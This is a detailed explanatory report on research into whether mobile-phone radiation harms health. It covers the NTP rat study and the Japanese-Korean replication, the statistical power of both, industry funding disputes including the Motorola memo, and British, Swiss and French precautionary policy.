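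The number of tumours was small. Heart schwannomas appeared in 5 to 6 percent of the males at the top dose, or about five rats in 90, and in about 2 percent at a lower dose. None of the unexposed males had a heart schwannoma or a glioma. If radiation did nothing, a split as lopsided as five against none would still happen about 3 percent of the time. If a single control rat had developed the tumour, the figure would be about 10 percent. According to *Are Exposures to Multiple Frequencies the Key to Future Radiofrequency Research?*, one of the study's reviewers said the partial results would not have reached statistical significance if the controls had had the usual number of tumours.

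In earlier NTP experiments, about 2 percent of unexposed males had developed gliomas and 1.3 percent heart schwannomas. At those rates, a control group of 90 would have no gliomas 16 percent of the time, no schwannomas 31 percent of the time, and neither tumour about 5 percent of the time. The absence of both in the control group was therefore unusual but hardly suspicious. Both kinds of tumour also became more common as the dose rose, a statistically significant trend that supports the NTP's finding.

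The NTP had released partial results in 2016, two years before the full report, reasoning that with so many phone users even a tiny increase in disease would matter. Physics Today quoted a complaint that readers of the press coverage learned why to be scared before they learned why to calm down.

NTP scientists also used a test called the comet assay to look for broken DNA in animals they had removed early from the two-year study. An electric current pulls loose DNA fragments out of a cell's nucleus into a tail, and a longer tail means more damage. The scientists found significant increases in damage in the hippocampus of male rats, the frontal cortex of male mice and the blood cells of female mice. They measured the damage only once, so they could not tell whether the cells would have repaired it.

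### The rats that lived longer

The exposed males outlived the controls. ARPANSA gives survival to the end of the experiment as 50 to 62 percent in the exposed groups and 28 percent among the controls. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* reports a higher maximum for the exposed groups, 68 percent at 6 W/kg. The FDA, which had requested the study, noted the longer survival in its response, according to Science Media Centre's *Mobile phone cancer link in rats*.

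The exposed rats' longer survival complicates the cancer results, because gliomas and heart schwannomas tend to appear late in a rat's life. Statisticians can adjust for survival, but the controls had none of these tumours, and adjustment cannot change a rate of zero. Longer life cannot be the whole explanation, though, because rats at the two lower doses also outlived the controls and developed few heart tumours.

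The NTP attributed the longer survival mostly to milder kidney disease, a common cause of death in ageing male rats. BfS's *Spotlight on "The international collaborative animal study of the carcinogenicity and genotoxicity ..."* (2026) offers a reason for the healthier kidneys. Laboratories usually keep rats at temperatures where the animals must burn food to stay warm. If radio waves supply some of the heat, the rats need less food, and rats that eat less live longer.

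The NTP says it kept the rise in the rats' body temperature below 1°C. ARPANSA and others think the rise at 6 W/kg was larger, because in the pilot study the researchers measured temperature under the skin and only after the exposure had ended. Later studies used implanted monitors that record core temperature continuously. If the critics are right, overheating might have caused the extra tumours at 6 W/kg. The finding would then be real but have little bearing on phones, since existing limits already guard against heat. Nobody has explained why only the males were affected.

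The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which houses the NTP, built a smaller exposure system to investigate heating, stress and DNA damage. The work was harder and more expensive than expected, and the institute has no plans for further studies.

### The repetition in Japan and Korea

In 2019 teams in Japan and Korea began a joint experiment to check the result. They bought male rats of the same strain from the same supplier and exposed them to a 900 MHz CDMA signal from before birth until two years after weaning. The signal ran for 18 hours and 20 minutes a day, ten minutes on and ten off. Each country had 70 exposed rats, 70 "sham" rats that lived under the same conditions with no signal, and 70 in ordinary cages. The teams used one dose, 4 W/kg, on which the human limits are based. *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation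 carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe et al., 2026) explains that the NTP's 6 W/kg had warmed the rats enough that heat might have influenced the tumours.

Both teams published in January 2026, and neither found a statistically significant increase in tumours of the heart, brain or adrenal glands. BfS lists the counts for the exposed and sham groups.

| | Korea, exposed | Korea, sham | Japan, exposed | Japan, sham |
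|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 70 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| Heart schwannomas | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gliomas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alive at the end | 58.6% | 54.3% | 64.7% | 42.9% |

The Japanese study reproduced the puzzling survival result more clearly than the tumours. In both countries the exposed rats ate less and had less kidney disease, and in Japan they lived longer. The comet assay found no DNA damage in either country, though the Japanese team ran it on only five rats per group. In the hippocampus, where the NTP had found damage in male rats, the exposed rats had 2.0 percent of their DNA in the comet tail, compared with 2.7 percent in the sham group and 35 percent in rats given a chemical known to damage DNA.

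In Japan, an amplifier fault roughly halved the dose for four weeks, and two exposed rats died when equipment malfunctioned. At least four exposed rats died early in Korea, according to Microwave News' *NTP Lite* (2026), and nobody has explained why. The Japanese paper's table lists a heart schwannoma in an exposed rat, but a passage in the discussion cites the absence of any such case as evidence against a link.

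### What a null result of this size can show

A null result means little unless the experiment could have detected the effect. Suppose that 4 W/kg causes heart schwannomas in 3 percent of rats, which is between the 2 percent that the NTP found at a lower dose and the 5 to 6 percent it found at 6 W/kg. The chance that none of the 70 rats in a group develops one is then 0.97 to the 70th power, or about 12 percent.

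Reaching statistical significance would be far harder. Even with no tumours among the controls, the standard test for small counts (Fisher's exact test) requires six in a group of 70. At a true rate of 3 percent, six or more would occur only about 2 percent of the time. If the effect was that small, each team was therefore almost certain to report no significant increase.

The Japanese and Korean studies combined had three heart schwannomas among 138 exposed rats and one among 140 sham rats, a relative risk of 3 with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 29. These data fit well with a true rate of 3 percent, which would predict about four tumours in the exposed rats, but they fit equally well with no effect. They count against a large effect. If 4 W/kg had caused tumours in 5.5 percent of the rats, as 6 W/kg apparently did in Chicago, the teams should have found seven or eight, and the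 chance of finding three or fewer is about 5 percent.

BfS reaches much the same view and says that the new results do not necessarily contradict the NTP's. ARPANSA concedes that 70 rats may be too few to detect rare cancers, yet it says in the title of its commentary that the studies agree that radiation "does not cause cancer in rats". Imaida and colleagues also admit the limited power, but describe their result as "strong evidence" against reproducible effects. That description fits a big effect at 4 W/kg, but the result is only weak evidence about whether there is a small one.

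The teams had planned to pool their data for this reason, but neither paper does so. Microwave News also reports that the Japanese team had planned a group at 6 W/kg and quietly dropped it. That group would have shown whether the American dose produced the same tumours in the Japanese chambers.

In July 2026 Ronald Melnick, Joel Moskowitz and Paul Héroux, all members of ICBE-EMF, published a critique of the design. Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) quotes their conclusion that using a single group at 4 W/kg and reduced statistical power "systematically biased the study toward null results" and made it impossible to detect a trend. They are right about the trend, because detecting one requires several doses. Testing guidelines call for at least three, according to *The Contribution of In Vivo Mammalian Studies to the Knowledge*, so using one was a real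 departure. Their complaint about using only CDMA is weaker, because the NTP had found both heart tumours and gliomas with that signal.

Imaida and colleagues had answered part of this in advance, writing that they meant to run a standard test for cancer, not to reproduce the NTP's numbers, and that they could not rule out very small changes in rare tumours. ARPANSA defends the lower dose because it avoids overheating, but the studies could have gained sensitivity without a higher dose by using more animals. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 3 percent from one of 1 percent, each group would need about 760 rats, more than five times the two countries' combined group size. Toxicologists have argued over doses and group sizes for decades. Melnick himself co-wrote a paper on the same problem in tests of chemicals, *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis Arising from the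 Design and Evaluation* (Melnick, Thayer and Bucher, 2007).

### The reviews of the animal evidence

Scientists who reviewed all the animal studies had reached opposite conclusions before the new results arrived. Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *In Vivo Studies on Radiofrequency (100 kHz–300 GHz) Electromagnetic Field Exposure*, examined 46 papers and judged the evidence for any link with tumours low or inadequate. The WHO commissioned its own review as part of a project it launched in 2019. In that review, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, Mevissen and colleagues (2025) reported high certainty that radiation increases gliomas and malignant heart schwannomas. They had moderate certainty for lymphoma and for tumours of the liver, lung and adrenal glands, and found no evidence for most other organs, according to ARPANSA.

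The two teams handled conflicting studies differently. Mevissen and colleagues judged the experiments too different to average, so they relied mainly on the largest, above all the NTP's. Their published protocol had included a plan to pool the results. Their review was the only one of the WHO's twelve without a pooled estimate, as Melnick and colleagues (2025) note in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation*.

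In March 2026 Belenki and colleagues at BfS pooled the results themselves. According to ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), they calculated odds ratios of 3.3 for glioma (confidence interval 0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 for heart schwannoma (1.51 to 54.84). Because the intervals were so wide, they lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to low. Mevissen and colleagues conceded many of the errors Belenki's team had listed, but replied that results from different strains of rat could not be combined, and that for rare cancers a positive study should count even where another study is negative.

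That reply is partly right, because small experiments usually miss a rare effect, so a negative one cannot cancel a positive one. But if reviewers count only the positive studies, no repetition can correct a fluke. "High certainty" is too strong for a finding that would be considerably weaker if one control rat had fallen ill. On the other side, ARPANSA concludes that the pooled figures and the new studies together do not support a link. The Japanese and Korean data will certainly lower the estimate for heart tumours. Yet the critics' own interval for those tumours is entirely above 1, so before 2026 the animal data did suggest an increase, though imprecisely. "Low certainty" describes that evidence better than either side's conclusion does.

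### Testing a signal that was going out of use

The NTP tested the signals of second- and third-generation (2G and 3G) phones. By the time it reported in 2018, 4G networks were widespread and companies were preparing 5G. The NTP pointed out that phones on 4G networks still used 2G and 3G for calls and texts, but carriers were phasing out the older networks. Verizon, the largest American carrier to use CDMA, closed that network at the end of 2022, the same year the Japanese and Korean teams finished exposing their rats to CDMA signals. The teams published their results just over three years later.

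How much this matters depends on how the radiation might do harm. If it acts only by heating, the phone's generation hardly matters, because the SAR captures the heat that any signal deposits. ARPANSA's *No evidence of brain tumour from mobile phone use in Japanese children* also reports that newer phones expose their users to less radiation than 2G phones. If a non-thermal effect depends on the pattern of the signal, a result for CDMA, whether reassuring or alarming, may not carry over to 5G. Some 5G networks also use frequencies above 6,000 MHz, and the NTP notes that the skin absorbs much of that radiation, so it would not reach the heart, the brain or the adrenal glands.

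The NTP's smaller successor chambers have the same problem, since they reproduce 2G and 3G signals but cannot represent 4G or 5G. The American institute gave this as one of its reasons for stopping. The Korean researchers intend to continue, and one of them, Moon Jeongik, told Asia Business Daily that the team would run large studies of environments with both 4G and 5G signals. If those take as long as the last experiment, the results will appear in about 2033.

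## Industry money and the science of phone radiation

When the FDA asked for the American rat study in 1999, the phone industry was finishing its own six-year research programme. The programme cost $27 million, nearly as much as the rat study later did, and its director had announced that it would end without any experiments on live animals. Its history explains much of critics' distrust of research that phone companies fund.

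### The lawsuit that started the research

In 1993 David Reynard, whose wife had died of a brain tumour, appeared on the American television programme *Larry King Live*. He was suing the phone maker NEC and other companies, alleging that her mobile phone had helped cause the tumour. About 15 million Americans had a mobile phone at the time. Mother Jones' *Cell Phone Nightmare Returns* (1999) reports that the industry's trade association, CTIA, answered the next day that thousands of studies had proved phones safe, when no such studies existed. There was plenty of research on radio waves in general, but GAO's *Research and Regulatory Efforts on Mobile Phone Health Issues* (2001), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, says most of it dealt with short exposures of the whole body. It therefore could not settle what years of holding a phone to the head would do.

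A court dismissed Reynard's case in 1995. By then CTIA had pledged $25 million for five years of research. The FDA offered to run a joint programme, but CTIA declined and set up its own body, the Scientific Advisory Group, later called Wireless Technology Research (WTR). CTIA put the epidemiologist George Carlo in charge.

### What Lai and Singh found

Meanwhile Henry Lai and Narendra Singh, of the University of Washington in Seattle, were looking for broken DNA in rats' brains. *Acute Low-Intensity Microwave Exposure Increases DNA Single-Strand Breaks in Rat Brain Cells* (Lai and Singh, 1995) describes exposing rats for two hours to radiation at 2,450 MHz, the frequency microwave ovens use. The rats absorbed 0.6 or 1.2 W/kg over the whole body. The researchers killed some immediately and others four hours later, then ran the comet assay, which the NTP later used, on their brain cells. Each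 group had about eight or nine rats. Neither the person who exposed the rats nor the person who measured the DNA knew which animals had received radiation.

The exposed rats had more breaks than the sham group at both times with a continuous signal, but only after four hours with a pulsed one. The increase was about 30 percent, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW researcher's wake-up call on cellphone radiation is finally getting heard*. These breaks were in one of DNA's two strands. A second paper, *Single- and double-strand DNA breaks in rat brain cells* (1996), also reported breaks through both, which are harder for a cell to repair. Lai and Singh knew of no mechanism for the breaks and were puzzled that the two signals acted differently.

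The magazine says government standards considered the exposure safe, which is only partly right. The exposure was well below 4 W/kg, the figure on which the limits are based, but 7.5 to 15 times the current whole-body limit for the public, 0.08 W/kg. It was closer to the American limit for a phone user's head, which is 1.6 W/kg, since different parts of the rats' brains absorbed between about 0.5 and 4 W/kg.

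### The attempts to repeat it

With industry money, Malyapa, Ahern and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis tried to confirm Lai and Singh's result. In *DNA damage in rat brain cells after IN Vivo exposure* (1998), they used the same strain of rat, the same type of exposure chamber, the continuous signal and the higher dose, and found no difference between exposed and sham rats. The study was probably large enough to detect the effect. By Lai and Singh's own statistics, their effect in this experiment was about 1.8 times the usual variation between rats, and a study with eight pairs of animals should detect an effect that strong about nine times in ten.

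The St Louis group did find a possible weakness in Lai and Singh's original experiment. Rats killed with carbon dioxide had more background DNA damage, and more variable damage, than rats killed by guillotine. Lai and Singh had put each rat in a closed box with dry ice, which gives off carbon dioxide, for a minute before decapitating it. This may have made their measurements noisier, but they did the same to the sham-exposed rats, and noise is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to produce one.

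Lai objected that the St Louis group had measured the damage differently. One possibly crucial difference was that Lai and Singh had used proteinase K, an enzyme that digests the proteins bound to DNA. Lagroye, Anane and colleagues (2004), in *Measurement of DNA damage after acute exposure to pulsed-wave 2450 MHz microwaves*, therefore ran the test with and without the enzyme, this time with the pulsed signal and a four-hour wait. Both versions detected damage from gamma rays but not from microwaves. The gamma-ray dose was four times the X-ray dose that Lai and Singh cited as a benchmark for their own assay, so the gamma-ray result shows that the test worked but not that it was as sensitive as Singh's.

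Motorola, then the world's largest maker of mobile equipment, also paid Jerry Phillips, a researcher in California, to test frequencies that phones use. He found more DNA damage at some doses and less at others, and suggested that slight damage had stimulated the cells' repair systems. That explanation is possible, but it would fit almost any pattern of results unless someone predicted in advance which doses would increase damage and which would reduce it. Phillips told the university's magazine that Motorola said the results were not ready for publication and offered him more money to continue. He published them in 1998 anyway, and his funding then stopped.

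The original finding was probably a mistake, or it depended on a laboratory detail that nobody has identified. The NTP's later evidence of DNA damage in male rats gives it a little support, though the Japanese and Korean teams found no such damage.

### The "war-gamed" memo

On 13 December 1994, before the first paper appeared, Norman Sandler of Motorola's communications department wrote to the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller about how to answer press questions. Microwave News printed the memo and parts of a draft strategy paper in *Motorola, Microwaves and DNA Breaks* (1997). "I think we have sufficiently war-gamed the Lai-Singh issue," Sandler wrote, provided that CTIA and the Scientific Advisory Group had "done their homework". A senior executive wanted a statement that would put "a damper on speculation". The draft recommended that Motorola put nobody on camera and leave the press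 to the advisory group. Motorola was also recruiting independent experts "willing and able to reassure the public".

The last phrase is the most damaging, because a company that looks for experts who will reassure people has already decided what they should conclude. The plan also treated the advisory group, which was supposed to investigate the risk impartially, as part of the industry's press operation. WTR denied belonging to any conspiracy. But *MOTOROLA MEMO RAISES QUESTIONS ABOUT WTR RESEARCH* (Gregson, 1997), an article in the trade paper RCR Wireless, reports that Carlo had written the introduction to CTIA's media manual that same month. It boasted that the industry's response had "succeeded in blunting unsubstantiated allegations" about brain cancer in 1993.

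Neither document contains evidence that Motorola altered or suppressed the research, or that it privately believed the result. The journal already had the revised paper by August 1994. The company's main scientific points were also reasonable, since Lai and Singh had not used a phone frequency and nobody had yet repeated their experiment. Motorola vice president Albert Brashear said in a letter headed *Motorola counters research memo* (RCR Wireless, 1997) that the company had been in touch with the two scientists for months and had commissioned an independent replication. He also cited a study of 93,000 Motorola employees, who had died of brain cancer less often than the national average. That is weak evidence, because employed people tend to be healthier than the general population.

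Other pressure on Lai and Singh is harder to attribute. In 1994 somebody complained to the National Institutes of Health, which paid for Lai's research, that he was misusing his grant. The agency accepted his explanation. The magazine does not say who complained.

### How Wireless Technology Research ended

Disputes over money and liability troubled WTR for much of its existence. RCR Wireless' *RESEARCH FUND MAY FALL $4M SHORT OF GOAL* describes a programme short of cash while CTIA spent hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to persuade customers that phones were safe. Scientists wanted insurance against lawsuits before they began experiments, and CTIA and WTR could not agree on how to provide it until early 1997. By then the programme had completed no studies of rats or cell cultures. Gregson (1997) reported in *WTR TO SKIP RAT EXPOSURE STUDIES* that Carlo conceded in October that there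 would be no animal exposure studies.

WTR had at first refused to pay Lai and Singh to repeat their rat experiment. When it later funded their follow-up work, they complained in an open letter that no other sponsor had ever imposed such conditions on them. Carlo replied by sending the university's president six pages that threatened legal action and said the two should be fired from the project. The university declined to intervene.

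In 1999 Carlo seemed to the industry to change sides when he said that new WTR results suggested a possible link between phones and cancer. He said the link was not strong enough to amount to a public-health problem but was serious enough for government and industry to pursue. RCR Wireless' *CONTROVERSY FOLLOWS WTR TO THE END* reports that Carlo had hoped to do the follow-up research for CTIA himself, but that this hope had nearly vanished after lawyers suing him subpoenaed the association. He denied all the allegations in those suits. WTR and CTIA refused to release the programme's audits, although CTIA said they were clean. The following year Carlo published a book that accused CTIA's president, Thomas Wheeler, of trying to play down the risks (Gregson, 2000, *Carlo book points finger at CTIA, Wheeler*).

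GAO found that WTR had produced some useful research, but many of the scientists and officials it interviewed doubted the programme's productivity and accountability. In June 2000 CTIA began a new programme on terms it had once turned down, with the industry paying for everything and the FDA helping to set the agenda and supervising the science.

### Results by source of funding

WTR is only one badly run programme, so finding out whether money influences results more generally requires comparing many studies. In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006) compared 59 experiments in which volunteers were near a phone-like transmitter while researchers measured outcomes such as brain waves, hormones, memory or blood pressure. They counted the studies that reported at least one statistically significant effect.

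| | Industry only | Public or charity | Mixed | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 12 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| With a significant effect | 4 (33%) | 9 (82%) | 10 (71%) | 17 (77%) |
| Outcomes reported (median) | 17.5 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| Participants and assessors both blinded | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Four of the 12 industry-funded studies found an effect, compared with nine of the 11 publicly funded ones, an odds ratio of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.78). The confidence interval is wide, but all of it is below 1, so the industry's studies had lower odds of finding an effect. Huss and colleagues had too few studies to adjust for every feature of study quality at once, so they adjusted for one at a time, and the ratio stayed between 0.04 and 0.14.

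The table does not support the idea that industry laboratories avoided spurious results because they were better equipped. Only one of the 12 industry studies kept both participants and assessors from knowing when the transmitter was on. Studies with mixed funding were the best overall, and they found effects nearly as often as the publicly funded ones.

Differences in study design are a more plausible explanation. Industry-funded studies measured hormones more often, never tested memory or attention, and placed the antenna next to the ear in only 4 of 12 studies, compared with 8 of 11 publicly funded ones. A sponsor could choose such designs to avoid finding an effect, or for innocent reasons. Selective publication is also plausible, and Phillips's account of his treatment by Motorola shows how it might happen.

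But publicly funded studies could be biased too. If radio waves did nothing, a study that tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level would have a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result, and a study with 17 or 18 outcomes would have about a 59 percent chance. On that basis, roughly seven of the 12 industry studies should have reported an effect by luck alone, and four did. Outcomes within one study tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the expected number, so four is unremarkable. Four or five of the publicly funded studies should have reported an effect by luck, and nine did. So either the radiation did something, or publicly funded researchers and their journals preferred positive results. Huss and colleagues accept that nobody knows which kind of funding produces more accurate answers.

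Around 2005, Lai made a rougher count of about 200 biological studies. He said that three in four of those without industry money found an effect, compared with one in four of those with it. His count shows the same pattern as Huss's, but he was a party to the dispute and did not account for the quality of the studies.

Industry funding cannot explain why most population studies of cancer found no increase. Public money had paid for practically all studies of disease in the population, which is why Huss and colleagues left them out. A 2023 verdict in Microwave News' *Motorola*, an archive of the newsletter's articles, that "Those who sign the checks, run the show" is therefore too sweeping when applied to cancer, the risk that worries people most.

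### Interests on the other side

Defenders of the industry reply that its critics have interests too, and some clearly do. Huss and colleagues excluded one experiment because a maker of devices marketed as shielding people from radio waves had paid for it. By 1997 a single Chicago law firm was handling several of the suits that blamed phones for brain tumours. Plaintiffs have as much at stake in the research as the companies do, because they need evidence of harm. Carlo stood to gain from further research when he called for it, and later had a book to sell.

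The charge does not apply to Lai and Singh's first paper, which they produced with a public grant. Campaigners can also be as careless with accusations as the companies. Ellie Marks founded the California Brain Tumor Association after her husband developed brain cancer. In an interview with the online science magazine Undark, she suggested that industry pressure might have influenced national cancer statistics, but offered no evidence.

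### Interphone's funders

The organisers of Interphone, the 13-country study of brain tumours, needed a way to accept industry funding without industry influence. *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, a later paper from the study, describes the arrangement in its funding note. The European Union paid part of the cost in Europe and Israel. Two industry bodies, the Mobile Manufacturers' Forum and the GSM Association, also contributed, but their money reached the researchers through the International Union against Cancer. Published agreements guaranteed the study's "complete scientific independence". Some Canadian centres had a grant that came partly from the wireless industry, through a public agency with similar rules.

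An intermediary of this kind stops a company from withholding money when it dislikes a result, though researchers may still wonder who will pay for their next study. The arrangement seems to have worked here, because Interphone reported a raised risk among the heaviest phone users, and critics of the industry have quoted that figure ever since.

No such arrangement could satisfy people who object to industry money itself. McLean and Patterson (2012), in *The regulation of risk*, quote a scientist who held that negative findings, often financed by telecoms companies, "have no meaning". A null result from Britain's own programme could not meet that standard either, because government and industry paid for the programme jointly.

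## Precaution in Britain and Europe, and how the public reacted

Britain's jointly funded research programme grew out of a failure of official advice. During the 1990s the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), a public agency, answered questions about phones and health. It had issued its exposure guidelines in 1993, when mobile phones were still rare, and designed them to prevent heating. By April 2000 Britain had about 25 million mobile phones, nearly one for every two people. Newspapers were reporting experiments in which weak radio waves seemed to affect cells or animals, and printing stories from readers who blamed their phones for headaches, epilepsy or brain tumours.

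### Why the official answer failed

The board usually replied that phones and masts complied with its guidelines. Stilgoe (2005), in *Controlling mobile phone health risks in the UK*, called this a "discourse of compliance". The reply was true, and a typical mast exposed the public to many hundreds or thousands of times less radiation than the guidelines allowed.

Stilgoe (2007), in *The (co-)production of public uncertainty*, drew on 31 interviews, mostly with scientists who had researched or advised on phones and health. He found that worried people were instead asking whether the guidelines themselves were still adequate, now that some studies reported effects below them. Showing that a phone meets the guidelines doesn't answer that question. The board knew about the reported non-thermal effects, but one of its advisers told Stilgoe that they "didn't fit into the model" for setting numerical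 limits. In 2000 the government's Office of Science and Technology defended the board on the grounds that it based its advice only on science and would not advise precaution.

The board judged that the reported effects were inconsistent and often came from poorly controlled studies, and later research has mostly supported that view. But the board was wrong to treat the remaining uncertainty as a matter for specialists only.

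It was also slow to see why people objected to masts. Many objectors used mobile phones happily, which puzzled the scientists, because a phone at the ear exposes its user to far more radiation than a mast down the road. One expert told Stilgoe that people choose whether to buy a phone, but can wake up to find that a company has put a mast outside. At the time, companies could build masts up to 15 metres high in residential areas without a full planning application. Any risk from a mast fell on the people living near it, although the whole area got a better signal.

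*Exposure Knowledge and Risk Perception of RF EMF*, a later survey of six European countries, found the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (not dangerous) to 5 (very dangerous), respondents rated a mast on a school roof 3.34 on average and making calls on a mobile phone 2.93.

### The Stewart inquiry

In April 1999 the public health minister, Tessa Jowell, told the NRPB to set up an independent expert group. She said there was no consistent evidence of a health risk, but that it would be wrong to ignore continuing public concern. Sir William Stewart, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chaired the group. The Independent reported that it had 12 experts, and Stilgoe notes that two members were lay people. The group held public meetings in Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh, Liverpool and London, and took evidence from campaigners as well as phone companies. It was not fully independent,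 since its secretariat was based at the NRPB.

The group worked in the aftermath of the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in 1996 they admitted that infected cattle had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Stewart told a parliamentary committee in 2001 that the BSE crisis had influenced his group. "Never again will any scientific committee say that there is no risk," he said.

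The group published *Mobile Phones and Health* (Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, 2000) on 11 May 2000. Its members concluded that, on the balance of evidence, radiation below the guidelines did not harm the general population. They also saw some evidence of biological effects below the guidelines, though not necessarily harmful ones, and noted that some people might be more sensitive than others. They therefore could not call the exposure "totally without potential adverse health effects", and recommended a precautionary approach until better evidence arrived. The main recommendations were these:

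- People should discourage children from making non-essential calls, and the industry should stop promoting phones to children. If there was an unknown harm, children might be more vulnerable because their nervous systems are still developing, their heads absorb more energy and they have more years of exposure ahead of them.
- Britain should adopt ICNIRP's limits for the public, which were about five times stricter than the NRPB's.
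- The strongest part of a mast's beam should not fall on school grounds or buildings unless the school and the parents agreed.
- Every new mast should go through the normal planning process, and independent auditors should check masts' emissions.
- Companies and the public sector should pay for a substantial research programme, possibly in equal shares, under an independent panel.

The stricter limits changed very little in practice. The group understood from manufacturers that every phone on sale in Britain already met both sets of limits. A mast at one two-hundredth of the old limit would still be at about one-fortieth of the new one. The group remarked that ICNIRP had given no detailed scientific evidence for its extra safety factor. It recommended the change as a precaution and to bring Britain into line with the rest of the European Union.

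The recommendation on children was more demanding but vague, specifying no age or number of minutes. According to The Independent, the group declined to give parents detailed guidance, saying they should see the evidence and decide for themselves. It was much firmer about phone use at the wheel, which it found substantially increased risk, and it advised drivers against both hand-held and hands-free calls.

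Stilgoe doubts that new studies explain the change in tone, though a few had appeared since the NRPB's last big review, including one from Bristol that reported an effect on volunteers' mental performance. His interviews suggest that the group had decided to be cautious from the outset, and that this affected how its members assessed the science. If so, it is hard to regard the inquiry as a neutral review. Still, the group did not exaggerate the danger, and said plainly that the evidence did not point to disease.

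Stewart also fell back on the guidelines when members of Parliament asked whether churches and hospitals should get the same protection from masts as schools. He replied that he did not much care where a mast stood as long as it met the guidelines. Similarly, a civil servant told Stilgoe that local planners could consider health effects, but that compliance with the guidelines was enough to address them.

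### What the research programme found

The government accepted the idea of a research programme, and in November 2000 the health minister Yvette Cooper promised several million pounds for it, according to Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research (MTHR) Programme began in 2001 with £7.36 million, half from government and half from industry. Its budget eventually reached about £13.6 million, or roughly 54p for each mobile phone in use in Britain in 2000.

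An independent committee, first chaired by Stewart, chose and supervised the projects so that no funder could influence the results. The MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2007* (2007) reports that 16 of 82 outline proposals were funded in the first round. Volunteer studies had to include a sham exposure and be double-blind, so that neither the volunteer nor the researcher knew when the transmitter was on.

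One project tested a result that had impressed the inquiry. In 2000, David de Pomerai's group at the University of Nottingham reported in *Nature* that weak radio waves switched on a gene that signals heat stress in tiny worms, apparently without heating them. Researchers had been looking for a repeatable non-thermal effect of this kind. The programme paid the group to continue, but the effect proved erratic, strong in some experiments and almost absent in others. With help from the National Physical Laboratory, the group found that the equipment was leaking a little power into the exposure chamber. This warmed the worms by only about 0.2°C, but that was enough to switch on the gene, and the group published the correction.

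The programme's other results were also reassuring. Its studies of volunteers found no effect on brain function. The MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013) summarised a study of almost 1,400 children who had developed cancer by the age of four. Researchers estimated each mother's exposure to mast radiation during pregnancy and found no link with the child's cancer. They had to assume that she had lived at the child's address at birth while pregnant, and could not count radiation from other sources. Another study compared just over 800 leukaemia patients with about 600 controls and found no association between phone use and the disease.

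Three projects tested whether the pulses that carry speech and data have effects that a steady radio wave does not, and none found a difference. The committee concluded that a signal's pattern does not play a significant role in how it affects the body. If that is right, old results for 2G phones are a better guide to newer phones than critics suppose. But the conclusion is rather broad for the evidence, because the programme mainly tested signals from 2G phones and emergency-service radios.

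In 2007 the committee still thought it was too early to rule out cancers that take more than ten years to appear. It therefore helped to set up COSMOS, a large cohort study that has since found no increase in risk. By the time the programme closed in 2012, it had supported 31 projects, produced almost 60 papers and found no evidence that phone radiation harms health.

This precaution was inexpensive and useful. The research it funded answered several questions that the inquiry had left open, without committing anyone to permanent restrictions. The worm experiment also shows that joint funding could work, since researchers used programme money to correct their own most prominent result.

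### Stricter rules in Switzerland and France

Switzerland went further than Britain. An ordinance that took effect in 2000 kept ICNIRP's limits as a general ceiling but added stricter limits on the radiation from each mast in places where people spend long periods, such as homes, schools, hospitals and offices. The added limits are 4 to 6 volts per metre, depending on the frequency, which is about a tenth of ICNIRP's. Because a radio wave's power rises with the square of its field strength, they allow only about a hundredth of the power.

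These limits apply to masts and not to phones, so they restrict the weaker source of exposure. They may even increase people's exposure, because a phone transmits at higher power when its signal is poor, and stricter limits could worsen coverage. The limits did not end the controversy either. In 2019 several Swiss cantons, including Geneva, tried to stop the building of 5G masts.

France also concentrated on weak sources. A law of January 2015 banned wireless internet from nursery rooms for children under three and required primary schools to switch it off when lessons did not need it. It also required mobile-phone advertisements to recommend a device, such as a headset, that reduces exposure of the head. The last rule is the most sensible, because holding the phone away from the head cuts the largest exposure most people get. Tests by the MTHR Programme had confirmed that wired hands-free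 kits reduce exposure if the user keeps the phone away from the body.

In September 2023 ANFR, the French agency that manages radio frequencies, ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, which had been on the market for almost three years. The agency had measured an SAR of 5.74 W/kg in a test that imitates a phone in the hand or in a trouser pocket, above the limb limit of 4 W/kg averaged over 10 grams of tissue. The phone passed a second test, which imitates carrying it in a jacket or a bag. Apple disputed the first result but changed the phone's software for French users, which brought it within the limit.

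The agency was enforcing the ordinary heating limit, not a new precaution, though some people took the order as a sign that the phone was dangerous. ICNIRP considers a dose of 40 W/kg potentially harmful to limbs and sets the limit at a tenth of that. The phone exceeded the limit by 44 percent and reached about a seventh of the potentially harmful dose. ANFR was still right to act, because a limit is of little use if companies can ignore it whenever the excess seems harmless.

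### Does precaution frighten people?

In accepting the inquiry's advice, the British government said that the recommended measures would reduce public concern. Critics expected them to do the opposite.

The sociologist Adam Burgess's 2004 book on mobile phones and public fear made the fullest case that official precaution feeds alarm. He considered phone radiation a "phantom risk" with no scientific basis. When a government advises caution, he argued, people infer that the danger is real, their vague unease becomes a definite fear, and protests and press coverage grow. He also thought further research unwarranted because phones could not cause harm. That claim was too strong in 2004, when few people had used a mobile phone for much more than ten years.

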